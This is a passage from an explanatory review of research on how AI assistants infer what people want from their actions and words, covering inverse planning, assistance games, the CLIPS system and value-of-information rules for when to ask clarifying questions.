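An assistant can easily solve a maze with three goals completely, but in larger problems it can't work out the best action in every situation for every possible goal before the person starts moving. The softmax rule also treats mistakes as random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the rule can account for deviations from the best plan only if they are not systematic. People who don't think far enough ahead make a different kind of mistake, because they may carry out a bad plan perfectly.

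*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems by assuming that people plan only a little at a time. In its model, a person considers a limited number of possibilities, carries out a partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the person acts, the observer gives less weight to hypotheses that predicted different actions. The observer extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or departs from it, which saves most of the computation. It can also bring back goals it had dropped.

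One test used a maze with locked doors and single-use keys. In one example, an agent must collect two more keys to get the blue gem it wants, but it immediately uses its first key to get closer. The plan fails, but the method still infers that the agent wants the blue gem. An assistant with this ability could offer to fetch a key, whereas one that assumed people plan well might conclude that the person wanted something else.

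In a small pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such episodes, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The new method's estimates correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, against 0.51 for a standard method that computes action probabilities in advance. When an agent turned back for a second key, the standard method treated the return as a series of slips and kept rating the wrong gem as the more likely goal, which helps explain the difference.

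The accuracy results were more mixed. Three-quarters of the way through the key mazes, the new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The standard method did no better than chance (33%) because it couldn't finish its calculations, but a version given the paths in advance reached 80%. In a taxi problem with only 125 possible states, the standard method was right 92% of the time and the new one 67%. Partial planning is therefore most useful when a problem is too large to solve fully. In the key mazes, the new method averaged less than a second per step, while the standard method took about two and a half minutes.

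Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered only finite lists of goals, with at most 20 in their tests. This limitation is common. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *CEMIR vs. FISER* that Bayesian methods of this kind depend on hand-specified goals and world models, which makes them hard to apply to open-ended instructions. Researchers now use language models to supply some of these parts. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to supply the components of a fixed probabilistic model, which counts social costs as well as physical effort.

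Such combinations can be too slow for an assistant that must keep up with someone moving around a kitchen. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to list possible goals with their probabilities in a single pass. During training, the model receives a higher reward if its goals are plausible before the person acts and make the person's actions likely, plus a bonus for spreading probability across goals. The reward is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule. In the corridor at β = 1, for example, the model would do best by giving coffee a probability of 0.88 after one step. No one has to label the training examples with people's real goals.

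Zhang and colleagues found that small models trained in this way were faster and more accurate than methods that run inverse planning at the time of use. They still need an estimate of how likely each action is under each goal, which came from a planning program in the grid worlds and from a language model in the household tests. Mistaken assumptions about how people behave can therefore become part of the trained model, where they are harder to find than a value of β.

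### From watching people to working with them

A goal such as "get coffee" can't express every preference. Someone may also prefer not to wake the baby on the way. Researchers represent such trade-offs with a *reward function*, which assigns a score to each outcome or action. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Its Bayesian form uses the same procedure as inverse planning, with reward functions instead of goals. The standard method in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' comparison was of this kind.

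*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the idea that a robot could learn a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that did this after watching someone make coffee every morning would come to want coffee itself, when it should learn to help with the coffee. Second, the method treats the person as acting alone. People who know that a robot is learning from them may slow down, explain things or show it where the spare coffee is, even though none of this is an efficient way to make a cup of coffee.

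Their alternative is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward, which depends on an objective only the person knows. Both know at the start how likely each possible objective is, and each sees what the other does. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without anyone programming either as a separate aim.

A small example shows how this changes the person's behaviour. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and the robot doesn't know θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would conclude that θ was below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes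 one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The person is choosing actions the way a pragmatic speaker chooses words, which robotics researchers call *pedagogic* behaviour. An assistant that treats a demonstration as ordinary behaviour will miss some of the information in it.

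Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated 500 people with different preferences teaching a robot to navigate. Robots learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from those that collected the most reward. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the teacher was moderately rational. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between preferences that led to the same best route. The simulated teachers knew how the robot would learn, whereas most users know less about how their assistants learn.

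Assistance games are hard to solve. The pair can in principle be treated as one decision-maker who tracks the assistant's current probabilities, but the calculations quickly become too large. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly dealt with small grid worlds and about ten or fewer possible values for the hidden objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version with repeated interactions, guaranteed to approach about 63% of the best achievable reward in the long run. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. Another option is to fix a model of the person in advance. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues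 (2024) do this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, which combines evidence from words and actions.

### Treating an instruction as a choice

Words and actions can be evidence in the same calculation because both are choices. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that to learn from any kind of human behaviour, an assistant needs the set of options the person chose from and a *grounding*, which links each option to what the assistant would do as a result. The softmax rule then gives the probability of each choice, using the average reward of the resulting behaviour as that choice's value.

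Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the choice suggests that they would rather it stop than continue what it was doing. An untouched carpet can also be evidence of what people want, if they could have walked across it and evidently went around.

For an instruction, the options are the other things the person could have said, and the grounding is everything the robot could do without violating the words. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey this by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Suppose the robot can either stay put or cross by a bridge, and the person could instead have said "Stay there". The right outcome is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 2. A person who wants the robot to cross will give the water instruction 73% of the time, and one who wants it to stay will give it 27% of the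 time. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the robot should be 73% confident that the person wants it to cross.

Jeon and colleagues describe this as equivalent to the rational speech act model. More precisely, it corresponds to the version for requests, in which speakers value words by the average result of the listener's actions. It shares that model's weakness that the options are usually implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an assistant with the wrong set of options may draw worse conclusions.

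The assistant can combine independent pieces of evidence, as the railway clerk did with phrasing and luggage, using a separate β for each kind of evidence. The person's choice of feedback is also evidence. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have corrected the robot probably thinks a correction wouldn't be enough.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies similar ideas to flight booking. If a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it is also the most expensive one, the choice of flight alone might suggest that the user likes both JetBlue and high prices, but the wording suggests that the user chose it for the airline. The paper's speaker model therefore assumes that users choose words both to get the right flight now and to describe preferences that will also apply later, and it gives these two goals equal weight.

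They paired people online to play a booking game. One player received a set of preferences and described the flight they wanted from three options, and the other tried to book the right flight over several rounds. This produced 2,568 messages. Lin and colleagues then measured how often each model, after reading the messages, could pick the user's best flight from three new options:

| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
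|---|---|
| Only the flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| Only the preferences the words describe | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Most of the improvement came from treating the user's words as descriptions of their preferences, and also using their choice of flight added only 1.3 percentage points. This gain tended to grow over several rounds, because users kept mentioning the same important features while each new flight gave some evidence about all of them. A click on the flight would have been better evidence than the user's words, because the component that inferred the chosen flight from those words was right only 74% of the time.

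The test may overstate how well the method would work for real customers, because it used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, and the experimenters assigned the preferences. Even in these games, some users described most of their preferences at once, while others said just enough to identify a flight. A model that could always tell whether to rely on the flight or on the description would have reached 62.9%. Lin and colleagues note that this is difficult because a user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may only be naming the airline to show which flight they want.

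## Combining words and actions in one model

An assistant in a kitchen or an office can see what people are doing while they talk, whereas one that books flights by chat has little besides the customer's words. Speakers rely on this. Someone can say "Can you hold that door?" without saying which door, because the listener can see which one they are walking towards. The listener still needs the request, since walking towards a door doesn't show that the person wants help. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system that uses both words and actions as evidence, called *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search* (CLIPS).

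Its main test is a two-player version of the maze with locked doors and single-use keys. A person wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot can help by fetching keys and using them to unlock doors of the same colour. In one problem, the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" when the maze has three red keys. The robot has to work out which one the person needs, partly from the person's movements so far.

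### A plan for two

In an assistance game, the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how the robot expects the person to act, and so on. CLIPS avoids this regress by assuming that people think of themselves and the robot as a team. It models the person as making one plan for both of them, such as "I'll get the blue key while the robot opens the red door", then doing their own part and expecting the robot to do the rest. Psychologists call this way of thinking *joint intentionality*.

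The softmax rule from inverse planning now applies to pairs of actions, one for each player:

P(both actions | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal via both actions)

CLIPS estimates β instead of fixing it. It starts with a prior over 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and updates it as the person acts, so the estimate of how rational they are falls if they wander about. In the maze, it also includes four possible sets of action costs, some of which make the person's steps cost twice as much as the robot's, to allow for people who would rather leave most of the work to the robot.

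### From a plan to a sentence

The modeled person sometimes describes part of the plan aloud. They look a certain number of steps ahead and pick out the actions worth mentioning, which in the maze are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors. They choose up to three of these at random and put them into a short formal summary, such as "robot hands me a key, and the key is red".

A language model connects this summary to ordinary English. The developers gave it 18 examples of summaries paired with sentences, such as "Can you unlock the door for me?" CLIPS doesn't ask the language model to write anything or to guess what the person wants. It only uses the probability that the model gives to the person's actual sentence after reading a summary. Several summaries of a plan could lead to the same sentence, so CLIPS adds them up:

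P(sentence | plan) = sum over summaries of P(sentence | summary) × P(summary | plan)

Using a language model solves part of the problem of alternatives. The model assigns a probability to every possible sentence, so no one has to list the phrases the person could have used. Developers still decide which actions are worth mentioning and how many of them fit into one request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because that training can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

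CLIPS only loosely resembles the rational speech act model, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as a version of it. The language model is given the summary but not the maze, so it assigns "the red key" the same probability whether there is one red key or three. A pragmatic speaker who could see three would have a reason to say "the red key on the left", and a pragmatic listener could draw conclusions if the speaker didn't. CLIPS resolves ambiguity by inferring which plan the sentence could summarise, and makes little use of what the person could have said instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their speaker model doesn't capture every reason for preferring one sentence to another.

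Modelling the speaker as choosing at random what to mention does let CLIPS cope with incomplete requests. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. A robot that took the request literally would deliver one key and stop. Suppose instead that a speaker is equally likely to mention any non-empty selection of the keys in the plan. Someone who needs one red key will always ask for one, while someone who needs two could mention the first, the second or both, and so will ask for one key two times in three. The request therefore favours a one-key plan by only 3 to 2, and the person's movements can easily outweigh that. Once CLIPS is confident that the person wants the red gem, it fetches both keys, because the person can't get there without them.

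The same assumption weakens the implicature that a user who says "Delete the old one" wants to keep the other folders. If users mentioned parts of their plans at random, not mentioning the other folders would be much weaker evidence that they wanted to keep them. An unwanted key does little harm in a maze, but an assistant with access to someone's files would need a speaker model that gives more weight to such omissions.

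### Adding up the evidence

CLIPS starts by giving every goal the same probability, then applies Bayes' rule each time the person acts or speaks.

In the corridor example, one step left towards the coffee machine makes the odds of coffee 7.4 to 1 at β = 1. Suppose the person then says, "Could you find some cups?", and that people who want coffee are five times as likely to say this as people who want the printer. The odds rise to 37 to 1 and the probability of coffee to 0.97. The sentence alone would give a probability of 0.83.

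Words help more when actions are less informative. At β = 0.2, the step gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, and the sentence raises the probability of coffee from 0.60 to 0.88. The two clues conflict if the person asks for cups while stepping towards the printer. At β = 1, the probability of coffee is then 0.40, and the assistant should stay unsure. Multiplying the odds is only correct if nothing except the plan connects the step with the sentence. If a person has misread the map, the same mistake might make them walk the wrong way and ask for the wrong key, and CLIPS would count it as two pieces of evidence.

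Some goals are hard to signal through efficient actions. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Placing the next block at the side is the only best move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the other shape. A perfectly rational person would therefore make this move every time for the wanted shape and half the time for the other, so seeing it can at most double the odds of the wanted shape. If the robot initially gives that shape a probability of 1/4, the move raises it to only 0.40, and the robot completes the wrong shape.

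Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality. The paper's solution is a robot that expects people to choose moves for the information they convey. The person in CLIPS doesn't choose moves that way, but they can talk. A sentence five times as likely under the right shape would raise that shape's probability from 0.40 to 0.77.

### Why the assistant ignores its own past actions

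Since the person's plan includes the robot assistant's part, an onlooker should treat the assistant's actions as evidence of the plan too. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the forerunner of CLIPS, which models an outsider who watches a person and an assistant cooperate and infers their shared goal from everything they do and say. Its estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.96. The assistant shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence in the same way, because it chose them without knowing the person's plan.

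Suppose the assistant has stood still in the corridor because it doesn't yet know whether the person wants coffee or the printer. The joint plan for coffee would have the assistant fetching cups, while the plan for the printer would leave it nothing to do, so standing still is more likely under the printer plan, say 7.4 times as likely. The person then steps to the left, which raises the odds of coffee from even to 7.4 to 1. If the assistant also counts its own stillness as evidence, the two factors cancel and the probability of coffee returns to 50%. The same thing happens after every further step, so the assistant never becomes confident enough to help and keeps treating its own inaction as evidence that its help isn't needed.

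Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation made this mistake. The mistake can also work in the other direction, where an assistant that fetched paper because of a wrong guess would take the paper as further evidence that the person wanted the printer.

CLIPS therefore updates each goal using only what the person did:

new weight of goal ∝ old weight × P(person's action | plan) × P(sentence | plan)

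If the person says nothing, the last factor is the probability of staying silent. In the terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, the assistant's action is an *intervention*, a change made from outside the process that the model describes. Such a change is not evidence about its usual causes, but its effects can still be evidence. If the assistant puts a cup on the counter and the person pushes it away, CLIPS counts the push as evidence because it is the person's action.

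### Choosing between two doors

After updating, the robot picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

Expected cost(action) = sum over goals of P(goal | evidence) × cost of reaching the goal after that action

In one problem, a person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 offers the quickest route to the blue gem, which CLIPS considers the likelier goal, so a robot that pursued only the likeliest goal would unlock it. But that would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS unlocks Door 3, which leads to both gems.

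As an example with invented costs, suppose the blue gem has a probability of 2/3 and the green gem 1/3. If the robot opens Door 2, reaching the blue gem costs 10, but the green gem becomes unreachable, which counts as a cost of 100. If it opens Door 3, the blue gem costs 14 and the green gem 12. The expected cost is 40 for Door 2 and about 13 for Door 3. The robot would have to be about 96% sure of the blue gem before Door 2 was better. That threshold depends on the penalty for making a goal impossible, so if the developer sets the penalty too low, the assistant will be reckless even if its inferences are perfect.

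Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this rule with a robot that picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursues it. That robot opened Door 2 about 66% of the time, and its plans across all the maze problems were 9% longer on average. It did better in the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, because it sometimes helped by luck while CLIPS confidently did the wrong thing. CLIPS got the goal wrong because the person had made poor moves for reaching the gem they wanted.

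The rule also assumes the robot will know the goal after its next move, so it assigns no value to actions that only gain information, such as asking which door the person means.

### How well it worked

The tests used 30 problems in the maze and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In each problem, a simulated person took some actions and gave an instruction, or several instructions in some of the household problems. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot should bring three of each.

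For comparison, 100 people each looked at 15 of the maze problems. They ticked the gems that the person might want, and the keys or doors that the robot should deal with. The table gives the maze results. Precision is the share of a method's chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of all the right keys and doors that the method chose.

| Method | Probability of the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
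|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | not measured |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | none | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | not measured |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25. No method could reach 1, because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the gem. CLIPS's goal estimates correlated with people's average answers at 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the median participant's own answers. In the household, the probability of the true goal was 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone.

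The comparisons with words alone and actions alone are the most informative, because they use the same system with one kind of evidence removed. They support the central claim that combining the two works better than using either alone, but the size of the gap depends on the test. In these results, each method stopped updating once the person had given the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the robot keep updating as the person continued, precision with actions alone rose from 0.43 to 0.88 in the maze, and recall rose from 0.40 to 0.90. CLIPS then scored 1.00 on both. An instruction is therefore most useful early on, before the person's actions have made the goal clear.

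When CLIPS continued to learn on the household problems, it became slightly more precise, but its plans became 12% longer on average. In one problem, the robot and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

### What the comparison leaves open

The simulated person was a favourable partner for CLIPS because it followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes. It acted independently only when the robot seemed ten times more likely to be acting at random than to be helping. The 100 participants watched and judged, but received no help from CLIPS themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the method interprets cooperative planners well, and that people interpret the same scenes much as it does. It doesn't test whether real users plan the robot's actions along with their own. *AssistanceZero* lists CLIPS among the systems that use planning to model people, and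 warns that such models can differ significantly from real human behaviour.

The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current language models. GPT-4V saw only the final picture of each scene, with no worked examples, while CLIPS had a complete symbolic description of the maze. Many of GPT-4V's mistakes were about what was in the picture, such as inventing labels for objects or missing that a gem was behind a door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that such a model might do much better with a symbolic description.

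A later paper, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this. It compared several models' judgements with people's in 30 two-player mazes of the same kind. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash worked from the pictures and the rules, its judgements had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's. The correlation was 0.53 when Gemini wrote a symbolic model of the scene before answering, and 0.78 when a Bayesian inverse planning program did the inference instead. Both the symbolic description and the explicit calculation helped on these mazes.

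OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did as well without either. Its correlation was 0.81, too close to 0.78 to separate the two. GPT-4o's was 0.36. But o3 was less reliable when the rules changed. In single-player mazes where one key could open every door of its colour, o3's correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for the Bayesian system. In one of these mazes, people realised that the new rule made a distant gem just as likely a goal as a nearby one, but o3 still favoured the nearby one.

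The study describes no spoken requests between the players, so it tests only inference from actions, not its combination with words. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 handled unclear requests in the same kind of maze about as well as people did when the models' prompts included worked examples. CLIPS's large lead over GPT-4V therefore doesn't show how it would compare with a newer model. The evidence that CLIPS gains from combining words with actions doesn't depend on that comparison.

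### Goals that no one listed

CLIPS checked every possible goal, of which there were four in the maze and between six and twelve in the household, and every summary that each plan could produce. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach stops working when there are too many possible goals, plans and summaries. The developers also did much of the work by hand, including listing the actions worth mentioning and devising a cost function for household tasks.

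One way to handle more goals is to propose a few plausible ones and check only those. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The program proposes words by completing the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard guesses that no longer make sense. If "i" is on top of "nk", "pink" seems likely. If the player then puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes much less likely, because someone spelling it would have had no reason to cover a letter they still needed.

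The program was about as accurate as one that checked every word, though it checked far fewer. It also matched people's guesses slightly better, partly because misleading first letters led it to make similar mistakes. A goal that the program never proposes gets zero probability, however well it fits the evidence. The program reduces this risk by proposing goals again after every action.

Guessing what someone wants in a kitchen is harder than completing words, because there is no dictionary of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggests learning from language models which smaller steps tend to go together, such as boiling water and adding tea. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model more directly. The model writes 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences, then proposes six actions the person might take at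 each step and estimates how likely each one is under every hypothesis. These hypotheses and actions replace the lists of goals and alternatives, but the result is only as good as the model's estimates. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* notes that people have to work out what someone's options were before they can reason about the choice, and that standard tests of inverse planning usually skip this step. The tests of CLIPS also skipped it, because CLIPS received every possible goal and action in advance.

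*AssistanceZero* avoids listing whole goals. Its assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible designs. A neural network learns to predict the person's next actions and the rewards of possible moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to decide what to do. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder placed or removed 158 blocks on average instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. However, the players could only move and place or break blocks, so the assistant never had to interpret a sentence.

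Zhang and colleagues also tested their trained language model by having it help people in real time. It too infers goals from actions rather than requests. They criticise earlier assistants, including CLIPS, for making strong assumptions about human behaviour, needing a lot of computation, or both.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines words and actions without a fixed list of goals. In the paper's example, a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. The robot judges pasta more likely than rice and fetches it. The person adds the pasta to the pot, which confirms the guess but leaves several possible dishes, so the robot asks about the sauce. The method made significantly fewer mistakes than the alternatives it was compared with.

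## Deciding whether to act on a guess or ask

The rational speech act model left the assistant 60% sure that "Delete the old one" meant the old invoices. To decide whether to delete them or ask first, the assistant also needs to know how much harm a wrong deletion would do and how much a question would bother the user.

Suppose the penalty is 20 for a wrong deletion, 3 for a question and 0 for a correct deletion. If the user always answers correctly, the penalty for asking is 3 however unsure the assistant is. The average penalty for deleting the likelier folder is 20 times the probability that it is the wrong one, which is less than 3 only if the assistant is more than 85% sure. At 0.60, the average penalty for deleting is 8, so the assistant should ask. At 0.89, the model's output when α was 4, it is 2.2, so the assistant should delete the folder. Raising α from 1 to 4 therefore also stops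 the assistant from asking, which the developer may not intend.

The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. If deleted folders go to a recycle bin and a mistake means a loss of only 4, the threshold falls to 25%, and an assistant choosing between two folders never needs to ask. The loss can also differ between folders. Suppose it is 100 for wrongly deleting the photos, because there is no other copy, and still 20 for wrongly deleting the invoices. An assistant that is 89% sure the user means the invoices should delete them without asking. If it is 89% sure the user means the photos, it should ask first, because the average loss from going ahead would be 11.

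Designers of software assistants have worked with this trade-off for decades. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* presents principles for automated help, using a scheduling assistant called LookOut as its example. One is to use dialogue to resolve the main doubts about a user's goals, while considering the drawbacks of asking.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the assistant's best action would be, on average, after it heard an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as a difference:

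Value of question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each question and picks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking.

When the assistant's guess about the folders has a 0.60 probability of being right, a reliable answer from the user lowers the expected loss from 8 to 0. Asking adds a loss of 3, so it is worthwhile. If the user is distracted and names the wrong folder 10% of the time, the expected loss falls from 8 to 2, and asking is still worthwhile. At 0.89, the same distracted answer lowers the expected loss only from 2.2 to 2.0, because the assistant's guess is already about as reliable as the user's answer.

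Some questions reduce uncertainty without being useful. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty, but the wood matters much more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

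Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze robot takes none of this into account, because its planner assumes the goal will be known after the next move. Planning researchers call this shortcut QMDP, and *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits it to Littman and colleagues (1995). It greatly reduces computation, because the planner only has to solve the problem separately for each goal, as if that goal were known.

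In the folder example, suppose the assistant is 60% sure of its guess and can delete, ask, or wait a moment at a penalty of 0.1. QMDP assigns an expected penalty of 8 to deleting now, 3 to asking, and 0.1 to waiting, because it assumes a correct deletion will follow either asking or waiting. Asking can never beat waiting, since QMDP assumes the assistant will learn the user's answer without having to ask. If the user does nothing more, the assistant will keep waiting.

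Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assistants should instead plan over their own possible future beliefs, so they can foresee what an answer would change. This is much harder to compute. Planners that do this can still undervalue questions when planning time is limited. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), planners that test their options by simulation tend to run fewer simulations of actions that gather information, because those actions delay the reward.

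### A cooking robot that asks when it is unsure

The robot that asked about pasta sauce uses a simpler rule. Ghose and colleagues call their method BALI, for Bidirectional Action-Language Inference. After each human action, a language model summarises the interaction in a sentence, lists plausible dishes and scores how well each fits. The robot then rates possible sequences of the next few actions by how well they suit the likely dishes and the person's stated preferences, and takes the first step of the best one.

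Ghose and colleagues describe BALI as asking only when the expected gain in information outweighs the interruption. In practice it uses two separate tests. The first decides when to ask, based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely:

Ask if entropy of the goals > interruption cost × log(number of goals)

The logarithm is the highest entropy possible with that many goals, so the interruption cost acts as a fraction of maximum uncertainty. This cost is highest just after the robot asks a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from asking several questions in a row.

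The second test is used to choose which question to ask. For each candidate question, the robot calculates how much each possible answer would reduce the entropy, then averages the results. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the likely dishes are oatmeal and a fruit parfait. For simplicity, the robot treats all answers as equally likely, which can make a question look more useful than it is when its most informative answer is unlikely.

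This rule includes the cost of a question but not the cost of a mistake. With two folders, the entropy is 97% of its maximum when the likelier folder has a probability of 0.60, and 50% when it has a probability of 0.89. An interruption cost of 0.7 would therefore make the assistant ask at 0.60 and delete at 0.89, as it should with the original costs. But it would make the same choices if the folders held irreplaceable photos, or if a recycle bin made mistakes harmless.

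Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated person was making one of 30 recipes, and the robot didn't know in advance which one. GOOD, one of the alternatives to BALI, infers goals from conversation alone. A mistake was any unnecessary step by the robot.

| Method | Mistakes per session | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% |
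| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions and a larger language model | 3.1 | 78.9% |

The robot asked about two questions per session. The answers helped it settle on the right dish much sooner, and its last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through a session instead of 60%. But mistakes fell only from 4.9 to 4.1. BALI without questions guessed the dish correctly about as often as GOOD and made far fewer mistakes, probably because many recipes share steps, so a robot can fetch the right bowl even when it has the wrong dish in mind. A robot deciding whether to ask about the goal should therefore consider how many mistakes the answer would prevent.

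When the robot had all 30 recipes and many ways of making each, it made no mistakes and asked 1.2 questions per session. There is little evidence from real kitchens. Three members of the research group cooked with a robot arm, which took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step. It asked one of them, "Would you use the pan or the bowl to assemble the dish?" and correctly inferred that the person was making a salad, but then poured in oil that the person didn't want.

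### Taking the stakes into account

Dong and colleagues tested their rule in a guessing game where a language model asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's illness, worth 10. Many assistants instead ask questions until their confidence passes a fixed threshold. That can work well when the stakes stay the same, as a threshold of 85% did for the folders, but the same threshold can't suit both animals and illnesses.

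The comparison favored the thresholds, because Dong and colleagues tried several and reported the best one for each question penalty, while their own method had nothing to tune. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method scored 5.01 when the penalty was 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, below a tuned threshold's 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0, so it must have asked questions that improved its score by less than the penalty. The method relies on the language model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for illnesses than for animals. If a model overestimates how much it will learn from an answer, it will ask too many questions even if the formula is right.

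An assistant can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. If the user is watching and can restore a folder from the recycle bin, deleting the one they more likely meant also serves as a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system Zhi-Xuan helped develop that considers this option. A language model proposes several things the user might want and simulates the user's reply to a question under each. It then estimates how good the next action would be after each reply. It does the same for acting immediately and being corrected, then picks the better option after subtracting the user's effort.

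In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given a few example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, a version that treated information as useful in itself was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when both used GPT-5.4-mini. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

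Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and accuracy didn't improve consistently. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning mostly to improve its answer, and little of it to consider whether the request was clear. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. More reasoning can't reveal which of two things a user meant if nothing in the conversation distinguishes them.

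### When people ask

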